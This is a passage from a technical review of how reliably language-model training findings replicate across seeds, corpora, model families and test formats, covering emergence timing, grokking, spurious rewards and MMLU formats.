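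Real training is less random than this calculation assumes. If induction heads appeared purely by luck, the spread in their timing would be wider than the observed 10%, so the models must make steady progress before the visible rise. The calculation is more plausible for patterns that give the model little useful feedback until it has nearly the whole pattern right, such as rules for combining bits.

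Changes to the training recipe can also shift when skills appear. Baherwani and colleagues trained 160-million-parameter models on another corpus with four seeds and tested them every ten steps. A short preliminary phase on artificial sequences tended to make in-context repetition appear earlier, but it did not consistently help with numbered lists. No run learned the copying task within 5,000 steps. The researchers warn that four seeds are too few for firm conclusions when timing varies so much between runs.

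### Broad phases at similar steps

Van der Wal and colleagues studied the same fifty Pythia runs and concluded that training follows a consistent course. Benchmark scores began to rise around step 1,000 with every seed, and most of the improvement came between steps 10,000 and 100,000. They also computed 14 statistics of the weights at each checkpoint, such as their average size and variance. From these, a hidden Markov model, a statistical method for dividing a sequence into a few recurring states, assigned each checkpoint to one of five states. The table shows when the runs changed state, in thousands of steps, with the spread across seeds after the ± sign.

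| Model size | First change | Second change | Third change | Fourth change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 million | 5 ± 0.7 | 38 ± 3.5 | 72 ± 2.2 | 108 ± 2.7 |
| 31 million | 7 ± 0.7 | 42 ± 2.6 | 69 ± 2.1 | 104 ± 2.0 |
| 70 million | 6 ± 0.6 | 28 ± 3.1 | 58 ± 3.3 | 94 ± 2.5 |
| 160 million | 2 ± 0 | 18 ± 0.8 | 61 ± 1.5 | 100 ± 1.6 |
| 410 million | 18 ± 22.6 | 35 ± 24.1 | 73 ± 20.9 | 114 ± 4.9 |

At the four smaller sizes, the changes happen at similar times from run to run. The timing of the fourth change, for example, varies by only 2% to 3%. At 410 million parameters, the timing of the first change varies by more than its average, even after excluding the two runs with spikes in their training loss. Van der Wal and colleagues do not explain this exception, but it gives a reason not to assume that timing becomes more regular as models grow.

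Training phases can be regular across runs even when individual skills appear at scattered times, because each phase reflects many changes at once. Suppose a benchmark depends on 100 skills, and each appears at an independent random step with a standard deviation of 20,000 steps. The average of those 100 steps has a standard deviation of only 2,000. Two runs could therefore have nearly identical benchmark curves but acquire the skills in very different orders. Baherwani and colleagues draw on a similar idea, the quantization model, in which smooth progress is the sum of many abrupt gains.

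The phases may also be regular because every seed follows the same learning-rate schedule. Van der Wal and colleagues found that the models' internal representations changed fastest near the end of the initial warm-up, when the learning rate peaks, and more slowly as the rate fell. Statistics of the weights probably respond to the schedule similarly. If so, some of the agreement between seeds comes from the shared schedule and is weak evidence of when the models learn particular skills.

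Van der Wal and colleagues nevertheless suggest that core language functions emerge at a consistent stage regardless of seed, partly because earlier studies had found that several types of attention head appear in Pythia between about 2 and 10 billion tokens into training. The results for single prompts limit this claim, because a type of head may appear at the same stage in every run without enabling every model to answer a given prompt at the same time, or at all.

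### Delayed generalisation

In grokking, a network first memorises its training examples and only much later, often suddenly, begins to answer new ones correctly. Because the change is so distinct, it is easy to time. Kataria (2026), in *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition*, trained small networks on modular arithmetic, where the answer is the remainder after division by a fixed number. Kataria counted a network as having grokked once its accuracy on unseen problems passed 95%.

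The main experiment used one seed for each of 384 recipes. To check how much the seed mattered, Kataria trained ten recipes with five seeds each. For the median recipe, the standard deviation across seeds was 8% of the average grokking time. In one of the slower recipes, the runs took 11,060 steps on average to grok, with a standard deviation of 1,503. Kataria reports a maximum of 18%, for a recipe close to the boundary beyond which networks may not grok within the 150,000-step limit.

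The published table also contains a recipe with a variation of 68%. Its runs were fast, averaging 350 steps, and one of the five failed to grok. At the other extreme, all five runs of another fast recipe took exactly 300 steps. The recorded times appear to be multiples of 100 steps, so percentages for such short runs mean little. The 8% fairly summarizes the slower recipes, but 18% is not a reliable upper limit.

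The seed had a small effect compared with the recipe. Doubling the share of possible problems used for training made grokking about four times as fast. Nearly all recipes led to grokking with strong weight decay, a setting that steadily shrinks the weights during training, but fewer than 60% did with the weakest setting. Of the 356 completed runs, 59 had not generalised by the end. With one seed per recipe, some failures near the boundary between recipes that generalise and those that don't may be due to the seed, as in the experiments with counting and addition.

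*Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (Hong and Hong, 2025) reports similarly regular timing in a 3.6-million-parameter model trained to write Shakespeare one character at a time. With all five seeds, the model moved from fragments to longer words in the same period of training. Like grokking in Kataria's networks, this is a broad change in one narrow task, so it does not show that individual skills in a general language model would appear at such consistent times.

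### Initialisation and data order

In most of these experiments, a new seed changes several random choices at once. These could affect timing in different ways, so it matters to separate them. The initialisation might put a model closer to or further from a useful attention pattern, while data order determines when the model is trained on examples that would reinforce that pattern.

The networks in Kataria's experiment saw every training example at every step, so there was no data order to vary. The 8% variation therefore shows that starting weights alone can shift the timing. The experiment did not test whether data order would add to the effect.

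For language models, the most useful material is a set of six extra Pythia runs with 160 million parameters. Three changed only the data order and three only the starting weights. Van der Wal and colleagues released these runs without analysing the two sources separately, and Nishida, Kiyomaru and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining*, later used them to study which texts matter at which stage. They scored the contribution of a training step by how far it moved the model towards its final weights:

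contribution = (distance before the step)² − (distance after the step)²

They then divided each step's contribution among the examples in its batch. Literary texts contributed relatively more early in training, and scientific and technical texts contributed relatively more later. This sequence was highly consistent when only the starting weights changed and varied somewhat more when the data order changed.

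This suggests that data order may matter more than initialisation for the course of training, but it is weak evidence about skills. Nishida and colleagues compared the patterns qualitatively, with three runs for each source of randomness. Their method also estimates contributions from saved checkpoints, and is least accurate early in training, when induction heads form. In a test on a smaller model, the estimates correlated with the exact values at 0.62 between steps 1,000 and 2,000, and at 0.95 after step 100,000. Above all, a text can move the weights towards their final values without producing any skill that a test would detect.

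*Pre-training under infinite compute* compared the two sources more evenly, but only by their effect on finished models. In the five-run comparisons described earlier, each had about the same effect on final loss. It also averaged the predictions of several models, which helps when the models make different errors, and changing either source alone gave most of the benefit of changing both. Either source is therefore enough to produce a different final model, but two runs with the same final loss may still have acquired a skill at very different times.

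The models in that work also trained on a small corpus repeatedly, up to 16 times in the tuned recipes. Because every example appeared again, an unlucky order early on probably mattered less than it would in ordinary pretraining, where most texts appear only once.

Elgaar and Amiri (2026), in *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining*, come closest to measuring how data order affects timing. They trained Pythia models on identical text samples in four different orders. One order was random, and the others sorted the samples by how common their words were, by the age at which people usually learn those words, or by the variety of their verbs. Using the same kind of phase analysis as van der Wal and colleagues, they found that the models went through the same sequence of phases in every case but spent different amounts of time in each phase depending on the order.

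But sorting the data is a much bigger change than using a new seed. A random shuffle keeps the mixture of sources roughly constant throughout training. Sorting by word frequency put more code near the beginning and more general web text near the end, so the models were effectively trained on a different corpus at each stage. Elgaar and Amiri also used three seeds for only the two smallest model sizes, 14 and 31 million parameters. Their phases, like those of van der Wal and colleagues, describe the weights rather than when a model first answers a prompt correctly.

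A direct test would keep the starting weights fixed, shuffle the corpus several times and record when particular skills emerge in each run. None of these three studies of language models did this. The six extra Pythia runs would allow a first attempt, because their checkpoints are public and Baherwani and colleagues' method requires only checkpoints. Together with the original run, they provide four runs for each source of randomness. With so few, the true standard deviation could be anywhere from about 0.6 to 3.7 times the estimate, so only a very large difference between the effects of initialisation and data order would be clear.

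## The same claim tested with different training data

In most of the repeated runs described so far, a new seed changed the starting weights and the order of the training text but not the text itself. Such runs can show how often and when a recipe produces a skill, but not whether the finding carries over to other corpora (claim 5), because any quirk of the corpus affects every run in the same way.

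Adding seeds does not solve this. Suppose researchers average the scores of k seeds on one corpus and use the result to estimate the average over all corpora. The variance of that estimate is

(variance between corpora) + (variance between seeds)/k

so a larger k reduces only the second part. If scores have a standard deviation of 5 points between corpora and 1 point between seeds, the standard error after 100 seeds is still 5.0 points. An error bar calculated from those 100 scores would be only 0.1 points, because the scores contain no information about other corpora. Ten runs on ten different corpora would have a standard error of 1.6 points, at a tenth of the cost. In practice the gain would be smaller, since many public corpora draw on the same web pages and so are not independent samples.

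### Which rule a model learns

In the question-formation task, a model can form a question by the rule of moving the first auxiliary verb to the front or by the rule of moving the main one, and the training questions fit both rules. In *Sometimes I am a Tree*, Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024) kept these questions fixed and changed the statements that the model also had to copy. One training set had no statements, another had only statements with a clause at the end, and a third had only statements with a clause in the middle. They trained a six-layer model on each set with 50 seeds.

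Every model answered new ambiguous questions perfectly. On questions where the rules give different answers, models that had copied mid-sentence clauses strongly favoured the correct rule. When the training data lacked those clauses, none of the 50 seeds produced a model that learned the rule.

Fifty failures in fifty runs give a 95% upper bound of about 6% on the success probability. A researcher who trained models only on a corpus without mid-sentence clauses could have concluded that this architecture does not learn the rule. Another fifty seeds would have made that conclusion look safer. Earlier researchers had attributed such preferences to the architecture or the training objective.

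Qin and colleagues found a similar effect when models had to put sentences like "My zebra behind the peacocks smiled" into the present tense. A model can match the verb to the subject ("smiles"), which is correct, or to the nearest noun ("smile"). When only 5% of the training sentences had a clause in the middle, models from most random seeds did worse than guessing on sentences with a phrase like "behind the peacocks". At 50%, models from most seeds learned the correct rule.

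The corpus also determined how much the seed mattered. In another experiment on question formation, Qin and colleagues mixed the two kinds of statement in five proportions and measured how much each run's accuracy changed between checkpoints 2,000 steps apart. Runs that settled ended near 100% or 0% accuracy, so they had adopted one rule completely. When one kind of statement dominated, most seeds settled on the same rule. With a more even mixture, more runs kept swinging between the rules, and those that settled could end up with either one.

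The variety of sentence structures had a similar effect. With fewer than five structures among the mid-clause statements, models memorised them and training was stable. With 5 to 20, results were erratic, and with 50 or more, training reliably settled on the correct rule. Low variation between seeds on one corpus is therefore weak evidence that a single run would be enough on another. These experiments used an artificial language with a vocabulary of 72 words, and Qin and colleagues caution that the findings may not extend to larger models or to training on many tasks at once.

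### How long a skill takes to appear

Training data can also change when a capability emerges. *The emergence of sparse attention* (Zucchet, D'Angelo and colleagues, 2025) studied this with a task simple enough to analyse mathematically. The model receives T random vectors, each with d numbers, and must apply a fixed linear transformation to the last one. It has to learn both the transformation and which vector to attend to.

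At first the model spreads its attention evenly, so the relevant vector gets only 1/T of it and the transformation improves slowly. The attention weights get almost no training signal until the transformation is partly right. After that, improvement in either one speeds up improvement in the other. The loss therefore plateaus for a long time, then drops sharply.

Repeating the relevant vector B times in each sequence shortens the plateau. In simulations of the simplest model, its length was close to

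1.51 × T^0.99 × d^0.49 / B^0.99

Doubling the sequence length thus doubles the length of the plateau, and showing the relevant vector twice instead of once halves it. In a standard two-layer transformer, plateau length scaled as B^−0.80, where B is the number of copies of the relevant vector, so a second copy shortened the plateau by about 43%.

Repetition across training examples also shortens the plateau. Suppose each example has probability p of using the same fixed vector as its relevant vector. The theory predicts a plateau shorter by a factor of √(p²d + (1 − p)²), which is about 4 when d is 64 and p is 0.5. The model learns the repeated case first, which directs its attention to the right place and makes the other cases easier to learn. But in the long run, this repetition slows learning.

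Zucchet and colleagues then used a recall task that models solve with an induction head. The model sees a list of paired tokens, then one token from the list, and must give its partner. Repetition within a sequence made the skill appear up to about four times sooner, and repetition across examples about twice as soon, even though the test contained no repetition. When the number of pairs in the list doubled, the skill took nearly five times longer to appear.

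Too much repetition led some models to learn a shortcut. If the same token appears several times in the list, a model can answer with the token most often paired with it, which fails when there is no repetition. A corpus can therefore make a skill appear sooner in training but also make it less likely to work on other data.

Aoyama and colleagues found no statistically significant effect of repeated word pairs on when induction heads formed in their experiments on natural text, so the factors of four and two may not apply to ordinary corpora. But both factors are far larger than the spread of about 10% between seeds in those experiments, so close agreement between seeds is no reason to expect induction heads to form at the same time on another corpus.

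### Thresholds in published models

In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) gave 56 existing base models the same additional training, since nobody can retrain every large language model on a common corpus. The models had not been trained as assistants and ranged from 70 million to 70 billion parameters. The researchers tested them on the multiple-choice exams of MMLU and the arithmetic word problems of GSM8K.

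In technical reports from late 2023 onward, developers began to describe using training data that resembled common tests, such as questions with answers, and choosing data mixtures by their effect on test scores. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues call this "training on the test task". They do not consider it cheating, because the test questions themselves stay out of the training data. But models with equal amounts of training can differ greatly in how much of that training resembled the tests.

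The researchers compared models from before and after November 2023. They estimated training compute C, the number of arithmetic operations, as 6 × parameters × training tokens, and fitted

accuracy = α × max(0, log C − c) + θN + r + ε

Here r is the accuracy of guessing, ε is noise, and N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones. The threshold c is a point of emergence across models rather than within a run. More compute doesn't improve accuracy until it passes this threshold, after which accuracy rises in proportion to the logarithm of compute. The coefficient θ is how much more accurate newer models are than older ones at equal compute.

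Newer models outscored older models by 7 percentage points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues then fine-tuned all 56 models on the same practice material, using about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other tests for MMLU and about 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. Both gaps shrank to about half a point and were no longer statistically significant. Older models gained much more than newer ones, and some that had scored no better than guessing rose well above that level.

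To check the explanation, the researchers took only older models and fine-tuned a copy of each of the larger ones. The copies scored 9 points higher than the originals on MMLU and 22 points higher on GSM8K, similar to the gaps between newer and older models. The difference disappeared after both groups received the same additional training.

The researchers also changed the question format. A model can choose from a list of options, or they can compare the probabilities it gives to each answer as a continuation of the question. The table shows the gap between newer and older models in percentage points.

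| Test | Answer as a continuation | List of options | List of options, after identical fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 0.8 | 7.3 | 0.5 |
| ARC-Challenge | 0.1 | 12.0 | 1.4 |
| HellaSwag | 1.2 | 11.4 | 0.9 |

Large gaps appeared only when models had to choose an answer from a list. Newer models were therefore better at answering multiple-choice questions, but showed little sign of knowing more for the same amount of compute. Memorised test questions are also unlikely to explain the gaps, since ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag showed no clear gap in their usual format.

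The apparent threshold for MMLU moved as the older models were fine-tuned. The table gives the threshold at four stages, and its last column shows how much of the variation in accuracy is explained by a linear fit to the logarithm of compute.

| Practice examples | Threshold (operations) | Variation explained by a straight line |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.3 × 10²² | 63% |
| 6,400 | 5.6 × 10²¹ | 80% |
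| 16,000 | 1.1 × 10²¹ | 91% |
| 64,000 | 5.6 × 10²⁰ | 95% |

The compute threshold fell by a factor of about 23, from the compute of the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model to roughly that of the 410-million-parameter one. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues used accuracy to measure both thresholds, so a change of metric cannot explain the drop. Without fine-tuning, the jump on MMLU remained even under the Brier score, a continuous measure based on the probabilities a model gives to the answer options.

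Before fine-tuning, Pythia models of every size did no better than guessing on either test. Training with more seeds would probably have given the same result and made it seem certain that scaling up this recipe was useless. After fine-tuning, Pythia followed much the same trend as two other families, Llama 2 and Qwen 1.5. The claim that "MMLU performance emerges at about 10²² operations" is therefore about models with little practice at multiple-choice questions.

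The comparison of newer and older models is observational, and the two groups differ in more than their exposure to test-like data. Models in one family also share much of their training data, so the researchers treated each family as a group when calculating statistical significance. The fine-tuning experiment on older models is stronger evidence because it directly changed how much test-like data the models were trained on.

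### Whether fine-tuning reveals a skill or teaches it

The original threshold was misleading if fine-tuning reveals a skill that smaller models already had, but not if it teaches them a skill they lacked, because the fine-tuned versions are then different models.

For MMLU, fine-tuning most plausibly teaches the models the format and reveals knowledge they already had. The practice questions came from other tests and amounted to 30 million tokens, or 0.01% of the roughly 300 billion on which Pythia was trained. The gap between newer and older models was also negligible when the format did not require a choice from a list. GSM8K is harder to judge because its practice material was 200 million tokens of mathematics problems, which the models went through three times. They could have learned how to solve such problems as well as how to format their answers.

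Marosi and Antal (2026), in *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, tested the distinction more directly. They trained chess models on the moves of complete games but left out the loss on replies to check. The models read these replies as part of the game but were never trained to predict them.

In positions where the king was in check, a 64-million-parameter model trained this way gave 48% of its probability to moves that would have been legal without the check, while a fully trained model gave them 2%. But when there were at least two legal replies, the legal reply that the first model ranked highest was the move actually played 64% of the time, compared with 68% for the fully trained model and 30% by chance. The first model had therefore learned most of its skill at choosing a good reply from positions without check.

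Marosi and Antal then restored the missing training signal. After a million tokens, 0.9% of what the model would have needed from scratch, about a third of its probability had moved away from moves that ignored the check. Its ranking of the legal replies did not change. The extra training taught the model to respond to check and revealed its existing ability to rank replies.

A trained model might learn any new rule quickly, so rapid learning alone does not prove that it was prepared for a particular skill. As a control, Marosi and Antal scrambled the labels of the correct moves in a fixed way. Models trained from scratch learned the true and scrambled rules at nearly the same speed. When training started from the same partly trained models, the scrambled rule took 2.4 to 16 times as many tokens as the true one. Much of the speedup from earlier training was therefore specific to the real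 skill. A similar control for GSM8K would show how much of the gain depended on what models had learned before fine-tuning.

The researchers repeated the experiment with country capitals in 7-billion-parameter language models, using two seeds. When they restored the training signal at the last checkpoint, the models needed 1.8% and 1.1% of the tokens required from scratch to reach the target. Two checkpoints earlier, they needed 15% and 22%, and from still earlier checkpoints neither seed reached the target. Models with low scores can therefore need very different amounts of further training to acquire a skill. Among models that scored near the minimum, comparing the scores of two models correctly showed which needed more training only 53% of the time, barely better than chance.

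Marosi and Antal also derived how a skill depends on the share f of its training signal that remains:

odds with share f = f × (odds with all of it) + (1 − f) × (odds with none of it)

The models compared have equal loss on the rest of the corpus. If a fully trained model has odds of 4 to 1 of responding correctly (80%) and a model trained without the signal has odds of 1 to 4 (20%), a model trained with 10% of the signal has odds of 0.1 × 4 + 0.9 × 0.25 = 0.625. Its probability of responding correctly is therefore 38%, which is much closer to 20% than to 80%.

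A version of this relation with no parameters fitted to the partly trained models worked well for replies to check and for capitals. It was less accurate for six other skills, sometimes by a wide margin, unless the researchers fitted extra parameters. Removing data nonetheless had a similar effect across model sizes. Results from models with up to a billion parameters predicted the delay for six skills at 7 billion parameters with a mean error of 0.058 in loss. A laboratory may therefore be able to learn from small models how changing the training data would affect a large one, even if it can train the large one only once.

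### Artificial languages before natural ones

Researchers have several times tested, on different data, the claim that a language model learns faster if it first trains briefly on strings from an artificial language, such as correctly matched brackets. In 2025, Hu and colleagues reported that in a single run in English, a 1-billion-parameter model trained this way needed 33% fewer natural-language tokens to reach the same loss.

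Riazhskykh, Luu and Bojar (2026), in *Instability of LLM Pre-Pretraining*, tried the method in six European languages. They used four bracket languages, which had 64 or 128 types of bracket and either required proper nesting or allowed brackets to cross, and two tokenizers (the programs that cut text into tokens), from the Llama and Gemma model families. They ran each combination with three seeds. The table covers the smallest of three model sizes and shows how many of the four bracket languages led to gains in all three seeds, mixed results, or losses in all three.

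| Language | Llama tokenizer: gained / disagreed / lost | Gemma tokenizer: gained / disagreed / lost |
|---|---|---|
| English | 4 / 0 / 0 | 3 / 1 / 0 |
| Czech | 3 / 1 / 0 | 0 / 3 / 1 |
| Finnish | 3 / 1 / 0 | 0 / 2 / 2 |
| Danish | 2 / 2 / 0 | 1 / 3 / 0 |
| Dutch | 2 / 1 / 1 | 1 / 2 / 1 |
| Albanian | 1 / 3 / 0 | 0 / 3 / 1 |

If the method had no effect and each seed were equally likely to gain or lose, all three seeds would gain an eighth of the time. The expected result for each tokenizer's 24 combinations would then be three consistent gains, three consistent losses and 18 disagreements. The Llama tokenizer had 15 consistent gains, one consistent loss and eight disagreements, so the benefit is probably real. The Gemma tokenizer had five consistent gains, five consistent losses and 14 disagreements, which is not far from chance. Results for the same language may share baseline runs, which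 would make these counts less reliable than counts from 24 independent trials.

Testing only English would have shown consistent gains in seven of eight cases. The original claim holds up in its original setting, but not as a general statement about languages. The tokenizer may matter because the experiment wrote each bracket as a number, which Gemma's tokenizer splits into digits and Llama's does not. Riazhskykh and colleagues compared the gains with more than 20 linguistic properties, such as sentence length and morphological richness (how much words change form), and found almost no relationship that could predict which languages would benefit.

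These models trained on only about 655 million tokens, in small batches of 32 sequences. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* tested the claim with about 32 times as many tokens and much larger batches. It used four English-dominated data mixtures and models of 500 million, 1 billion and 3 billion parameters. The preliminary phase raised the average score on ten tests by at least 0.6 points in nine of the 12 combinations of mixture and model size. An equally long preliminary phase on ordinary text had little effect, so the gain did not come from extra training alone.

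Most of the exceptions came from one corpus, the OLMo3 mixture, which contains a relatively large share of scientific and technical text. The effect there was −0.5 points at 1 billion parameters and zero at 3 billion. On another mixture, Marin, three 3-billion-parameter runs with different seeds gained between 1.7 and 1.9 points. With so little variation between seeds, the zero on OLMo3 seems unlikely to be chance alone. But each OLMo3 result comes from a single run, and Qin and colleagues' experiments give reason to doubt that seeds matter this little on every corpus.

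The researchers changed the composition of Marin to find out which property of the data mattered. Raising the share of mathematics from 1.3% to 17% left the gain at 2.0 points. Removing all web text, leaving only code and mathematics, reduced the gain to 0.2 points. Neither result explains OLMo3, which is mostly web text.

The results also went against the original explanation, that bracket languages teach models something about grammar. If they did, scores on a grammar test should have improved reliably, but scores rose by more than they fluctuated between checkpoints in only one of the 12 combinations. In all 12, the models became better at repeating a list of nouns from earlier in a text. Preliminary training on patterns with no grammar, produced by a simple rule that updates a grid of cells, worked nearly as well as training on brackets. The benefit therefore seems to come from practice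 at finding earlier items in a sequence.

In *Logic Before Language*, Cheng, Aletras and Valentino (2026) found a further benefit from artificial data, using a 254-million-parameter model and 100 billion tokens of educational web text. The model averaged 87.4% on 17 simple language tasks when it was first trained on formal logic, compared with 80.3% when it was first trained on bracket languages and 77.3% with no preliminary training. However, the researchers included only tasks on which at least one model with preliminary training had reached 80%, which could favour those models over the ordinary one. The experiment also used only one web text corpus, so it extends the claim to a new kind of artificial data but not to new natural text.

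### A reward experiment that depended on the model family

Fine-tuning experiments have the same problem, because their results can depend on the starting model's training data. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) showed this in *Spurious Rewards*, using reinforcement learning on mathematics problems. In the usual method, a model writes several answers to each problem, a program rewards the correct ones, and training makes rewarded answers more likely.

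Shao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model widely used in such research. Rewarding correct answers raised its score on MATH-500, a 500-problem test, by 29.1 percentage points. Rewarding particular wrong answers raised it by 24.1, and rewarding answers at random raised it by 21.4. Most of the improvement therefore did not require rewards that distinguished right answers from wrong ones.

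Random and incorrect rewards almost never helped Llama and OLMo models. Two recent training methods that had worked well on Qwen models also often failed on these models. Repeating the Qwen experiments with more seeds could not have revealed this, because every run would have started from the same pretrained model.

Shao and colleagues traced much of the difference to Qwen2.5-Math-7B's existing tendency to write Python code as part of its reasoning, even though it couldn't run the code. It did this in 65% of its answers, and those answers were right about 61% of the time, far more often than answers without code. After training with random rewards, code appeared in more than 90% of answers. Simply making the model begin with a sentence about using Python raised its score by 15 points, while the same sentence lowered a Llama model's score by nearly 22.

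In the 2026 version of their paper, Shao and colleagues show that clipping, which limits how far each training update can change the probability of a token, tends to strengthen behaviour that is already common, even when rewards are random. Without clipping, random rewards should have no effect on average, because the training algorithm compares each reward with the average for its group of answers. When Shao and colleagues removed clipping, runs with different seeds improved or got worse by chance.

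*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes another explanation, that the training helps Qwen models retrieve memorised answers. The two mechanisms could operate together. Both depend on what the model learned in pretraining. But model families also differ in architecture and other settings, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of the pretraining data.

Even within one family, the outcome can change with the stage of pretraining. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) applied reinforcement learning to successive checkpoints of an OLMo-2 model, using artificial arithmetic problems. Early checkpoints barely improved even with correct rewards, and later ones improved only with correct rewards. With checkpoints from mid-training, a later phase with a different data mixture, some runs with random rewards also reached high accuracy. Random rewards failed on the finished OLMo model in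 Shao and colleagues' experiments, but that result does not hold across the OLMo family and may depend on the task as well as the checkpoint.

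## The same claim tested with different tasks and scores

A finding can hold across seeds and corpora and still apply to only one kind of test. Researchers infer a capability such as arithmetic or factual knowledge from a model's score on particular questions in a particular format. A sudden rise in that score may only mean that the model has learned the format, or one component skill that the questions happen to require.

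The choice of questions also affects how much a score changes when a model learns a skill. For example, a model that adds digits correctly but cannot carry would get 23 + 45 right and 27 + 45 wrong. Of the 100 possible pairs of final digits, 55 add up to nine or less and need no carry. If a test used all pairs equally often, and the tens digits never needed a carry, the model would score 55%. Once it learned to carry, its score would rise from 55% to 100% on this test and from zero to 100% on a test where every sum needs a carry. It would stay at 100% on a test where no sum does.

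### MMLU in two formats

Madaan and colleagues compared the same two MMLU formats that Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues used, testing the ten 7-billion-parameter models from their study of seed variance. The model either picks a letter from a list of options or, in the format called cloze, ranks the answer texts by how likely they are to follow the question. The table shows the results after training on 210 billion tokens. Random guessing would score 25% in both formats.

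| Measure | Lettered options | Text of the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy | 25.9% | 37.5% |
| Standard deviation across seeds | 0.49 points | 0.12 points |
| Average probability of the correct answer | 0.251 | 0.270 |
| Rank correlation between accuracy and training time | 0.09 | 0.95 |

The rank correlation compares every pair of checkpoints in a run. If there are no ties, a value of 0.95 means that the later checkpoint scored higher in 97.5% of pairs, and a value of 0.09 means that it did so in 54.5%. Accuracy therefore rose steadily when the models chose between texts and hardly changed when they chose between letters. The probability of the correct letter also stayed close to 0.25, so all-or-nothing scoring does not explain why accuracy hardly changed on letters.

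Madaan and colleagues then trained one larger model, with 13 billion parameters, for longer. At about 800 billion tokens, its score in the lettered format jumped suddenly, whether measured by accuracy or by probability. From then on, it did better with letters than with texts. Large finished models also tend to do better with letters. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 3, for example, scored 78.7% with letters and 60.6% with texts.

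These results would have supported three incompatible claims about the same exam questions. Someone who tested the 7-billion-parameter models with letters could have concluded that the recipe does not produce academic knowledge, and would have found the same result with all ten seeds. The larger model's lettered score suggests that this knowledge emerges abruptly at 800 billion tokens. The cloze scores suggest that it builds up gradually from much earlier, with no point of emergence.

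The most plausible reading is that the models acquired knowledge gradually and learned to match an answer to its letter later. The experiments in which practice at multiple-choice questions lowered the compute threshold for MMLU also support this reading. But the 800-billion-token figure comes from one run, so we can't infer from it when a model trained with another seed would make the jump. We also can't tell from this experiment whether the smaller models would have jumped too, because their training stopped at 210 billion tokens.

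Across 70 models, scores in the two formats had a correlation of 0.92. Madaan and colleagues recommend the cloze format for comparing training recipes at small scale because it is less noisy and still seems to predict the final score in the letter format. The correlation is good evidence that the formats rank models similarly, although the models ranged from 0.5 to 236 billion parameters, and the largest would probably do well on almost any test. Scores in the two formats could also correlate highly across models but rise at very different times within a training run.

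### One fact in six formats

MMLU scores combine thousands of questions, so they cannot show when a model learned a particular fact. *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (Elhelo, Globerson and Geva, 2026) followed 230 facts, such as Paris being the capital of France, through the training of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model. It tested each fact in six formats at 105 checkpoints, with ten wordings per format.

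Because guessing works better in some formats than in others, they rescaled each probability:

adjusted probability = (probability of the correct answer − chance) / (1 − chance)

A fact counted as available in a format once its average adjusted probability passed 0.6. This meant a raw probability above 0.60 when the model had to produce the answer, 0.70 when it chose among four options, and 0.80 when it judged a statement true or false. A format counted as emerged at the first checkpoint where at least a quarter of the facts were available in it.

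If the model stores each fact once and draws on that store in every format, a fact should become available in a new format as soon as that format has emerged and the fact is available in some other format. For example, if the model could complete "The capital city of France is" at step 70,000, and multiple choice emerged at step 99,000, the model should be able to pick Paris from a list by step 99,000. The last column shows how often facts became available by the predicted step.

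| Format | Step at which the format emerged | Facts available on time |
|---|---|---|
| Continue a plain sentence | 70,000 | 31.9% |
| Fill in a blank | 70,000 | 47.4% |
| Answer an open question | 85,000 | 49.7% |
| Choose the right answer from four | 99,000 | 72.3% |
| Choose the wrong answer from two | 868,000 | 41.9% |
| Judge a statement true or false | After the main phase, in long-context training | 65.3% |

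Of the 1,031 combinations of fact and format that could test the prediction, 47.9% missed the deadline. The share changed little when Elhelo and colleagues moved the cutoff from 0.6 to 0.4 (50.9%) or 0.8 (49.2%), so the result does not depend on many facts scoring just below 0.6.

The direction of transfer also mattered. Once the model could use a fact to continue a sentence, the fact was on time in the other formats in 62% to 94% of cases. Facts that the model had acquired by choosing right or wrong answers were on time in only 3% to 42% of cases, except for true-or-false statements, where rates were higher. This is probably because recognising an answer in a list takes less knowledge than producing it. A researcher who tracked only multiple choice could therefore credit a model with facts that it could not yet state.

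The steps in the table all come from one training run, so they don't show how the timing would vary between seeds. Main-phase checkpoints were about 14,000 steps apart, and the ability to continue a sentence emerged only one or two checkpoints apart from the abilities to answer a question and choose the right option. Another seed could easily reverse that order. The delay before the model could choose wrong answers is much harder to attribute to chance, since that ability emerged after almost nine times as many steps as ordinary multiple choice.

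A second OLMo model, with 32 billion parameters, missed the deadline in 50.3% of combinations. This was also a single run, on a model from the same family. One run is enough to refute the general claim that a model can use a fact in every format as soon as it has learned both the fact and the format, but not to establish how long the delay usually is.

Elhelo and colleagues also looked for the cause inside four finished models from the OLMo 2 and Gemma 2 families. For each combination of fact and format, they searched for a small set of attention heads and neurons that the answer depended on. In a test on countries' official languages, disabling such a set in an OLMo 2 model reduced accuracy on its own combination by 29% to 89%. Accuracy on the same fact in other formats, or on other facts in the same format, fell by at most 8%. The differences between formats therefore come from how these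 models retrieve facts as well as from how the researchers scored the answers.

### Sudden skills under a smooth average

Combining many skills into one score can hide abrupt changes, as in the earlier example of a benchmark that depends on 100 skills. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, turned this idea into a theory of why average loss falls so smoothly as models grow. They assume that a model either has or lacks each of many separate skills, and that it learns the most frequently useful ones first. The share of predictions that need the kth skill is proportional to k^−(α+1), where α is a positive constant. If every skill lowers the loss by the same amount on the predictions that need it, then after n skills

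average loss − lowest possible loss ∝ n^−α

This is a smooth power law, even though each step along it is a sudden gain. With α = 0.4, doubling the number of skills cuts the remaining avoidable loss by 24%.

"The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling" tested whether a smooth average loss can hide abrupt learning on individual subtasks. It used an artificial task with 500 subtasks, in each of which a small network had to determine whether three particular bits out of 100 contained an odd number of 1s. A separate set of bits showed which subtask applied. Subtask frequencies followed a power law with α = 0.4, so the 100th most common subtask came up in about one example in 1,800, and learning it barely changed the average loss. The loss on each subtask stayed flat for a time and then dropped, while the average over all subtasks declined smoothly.

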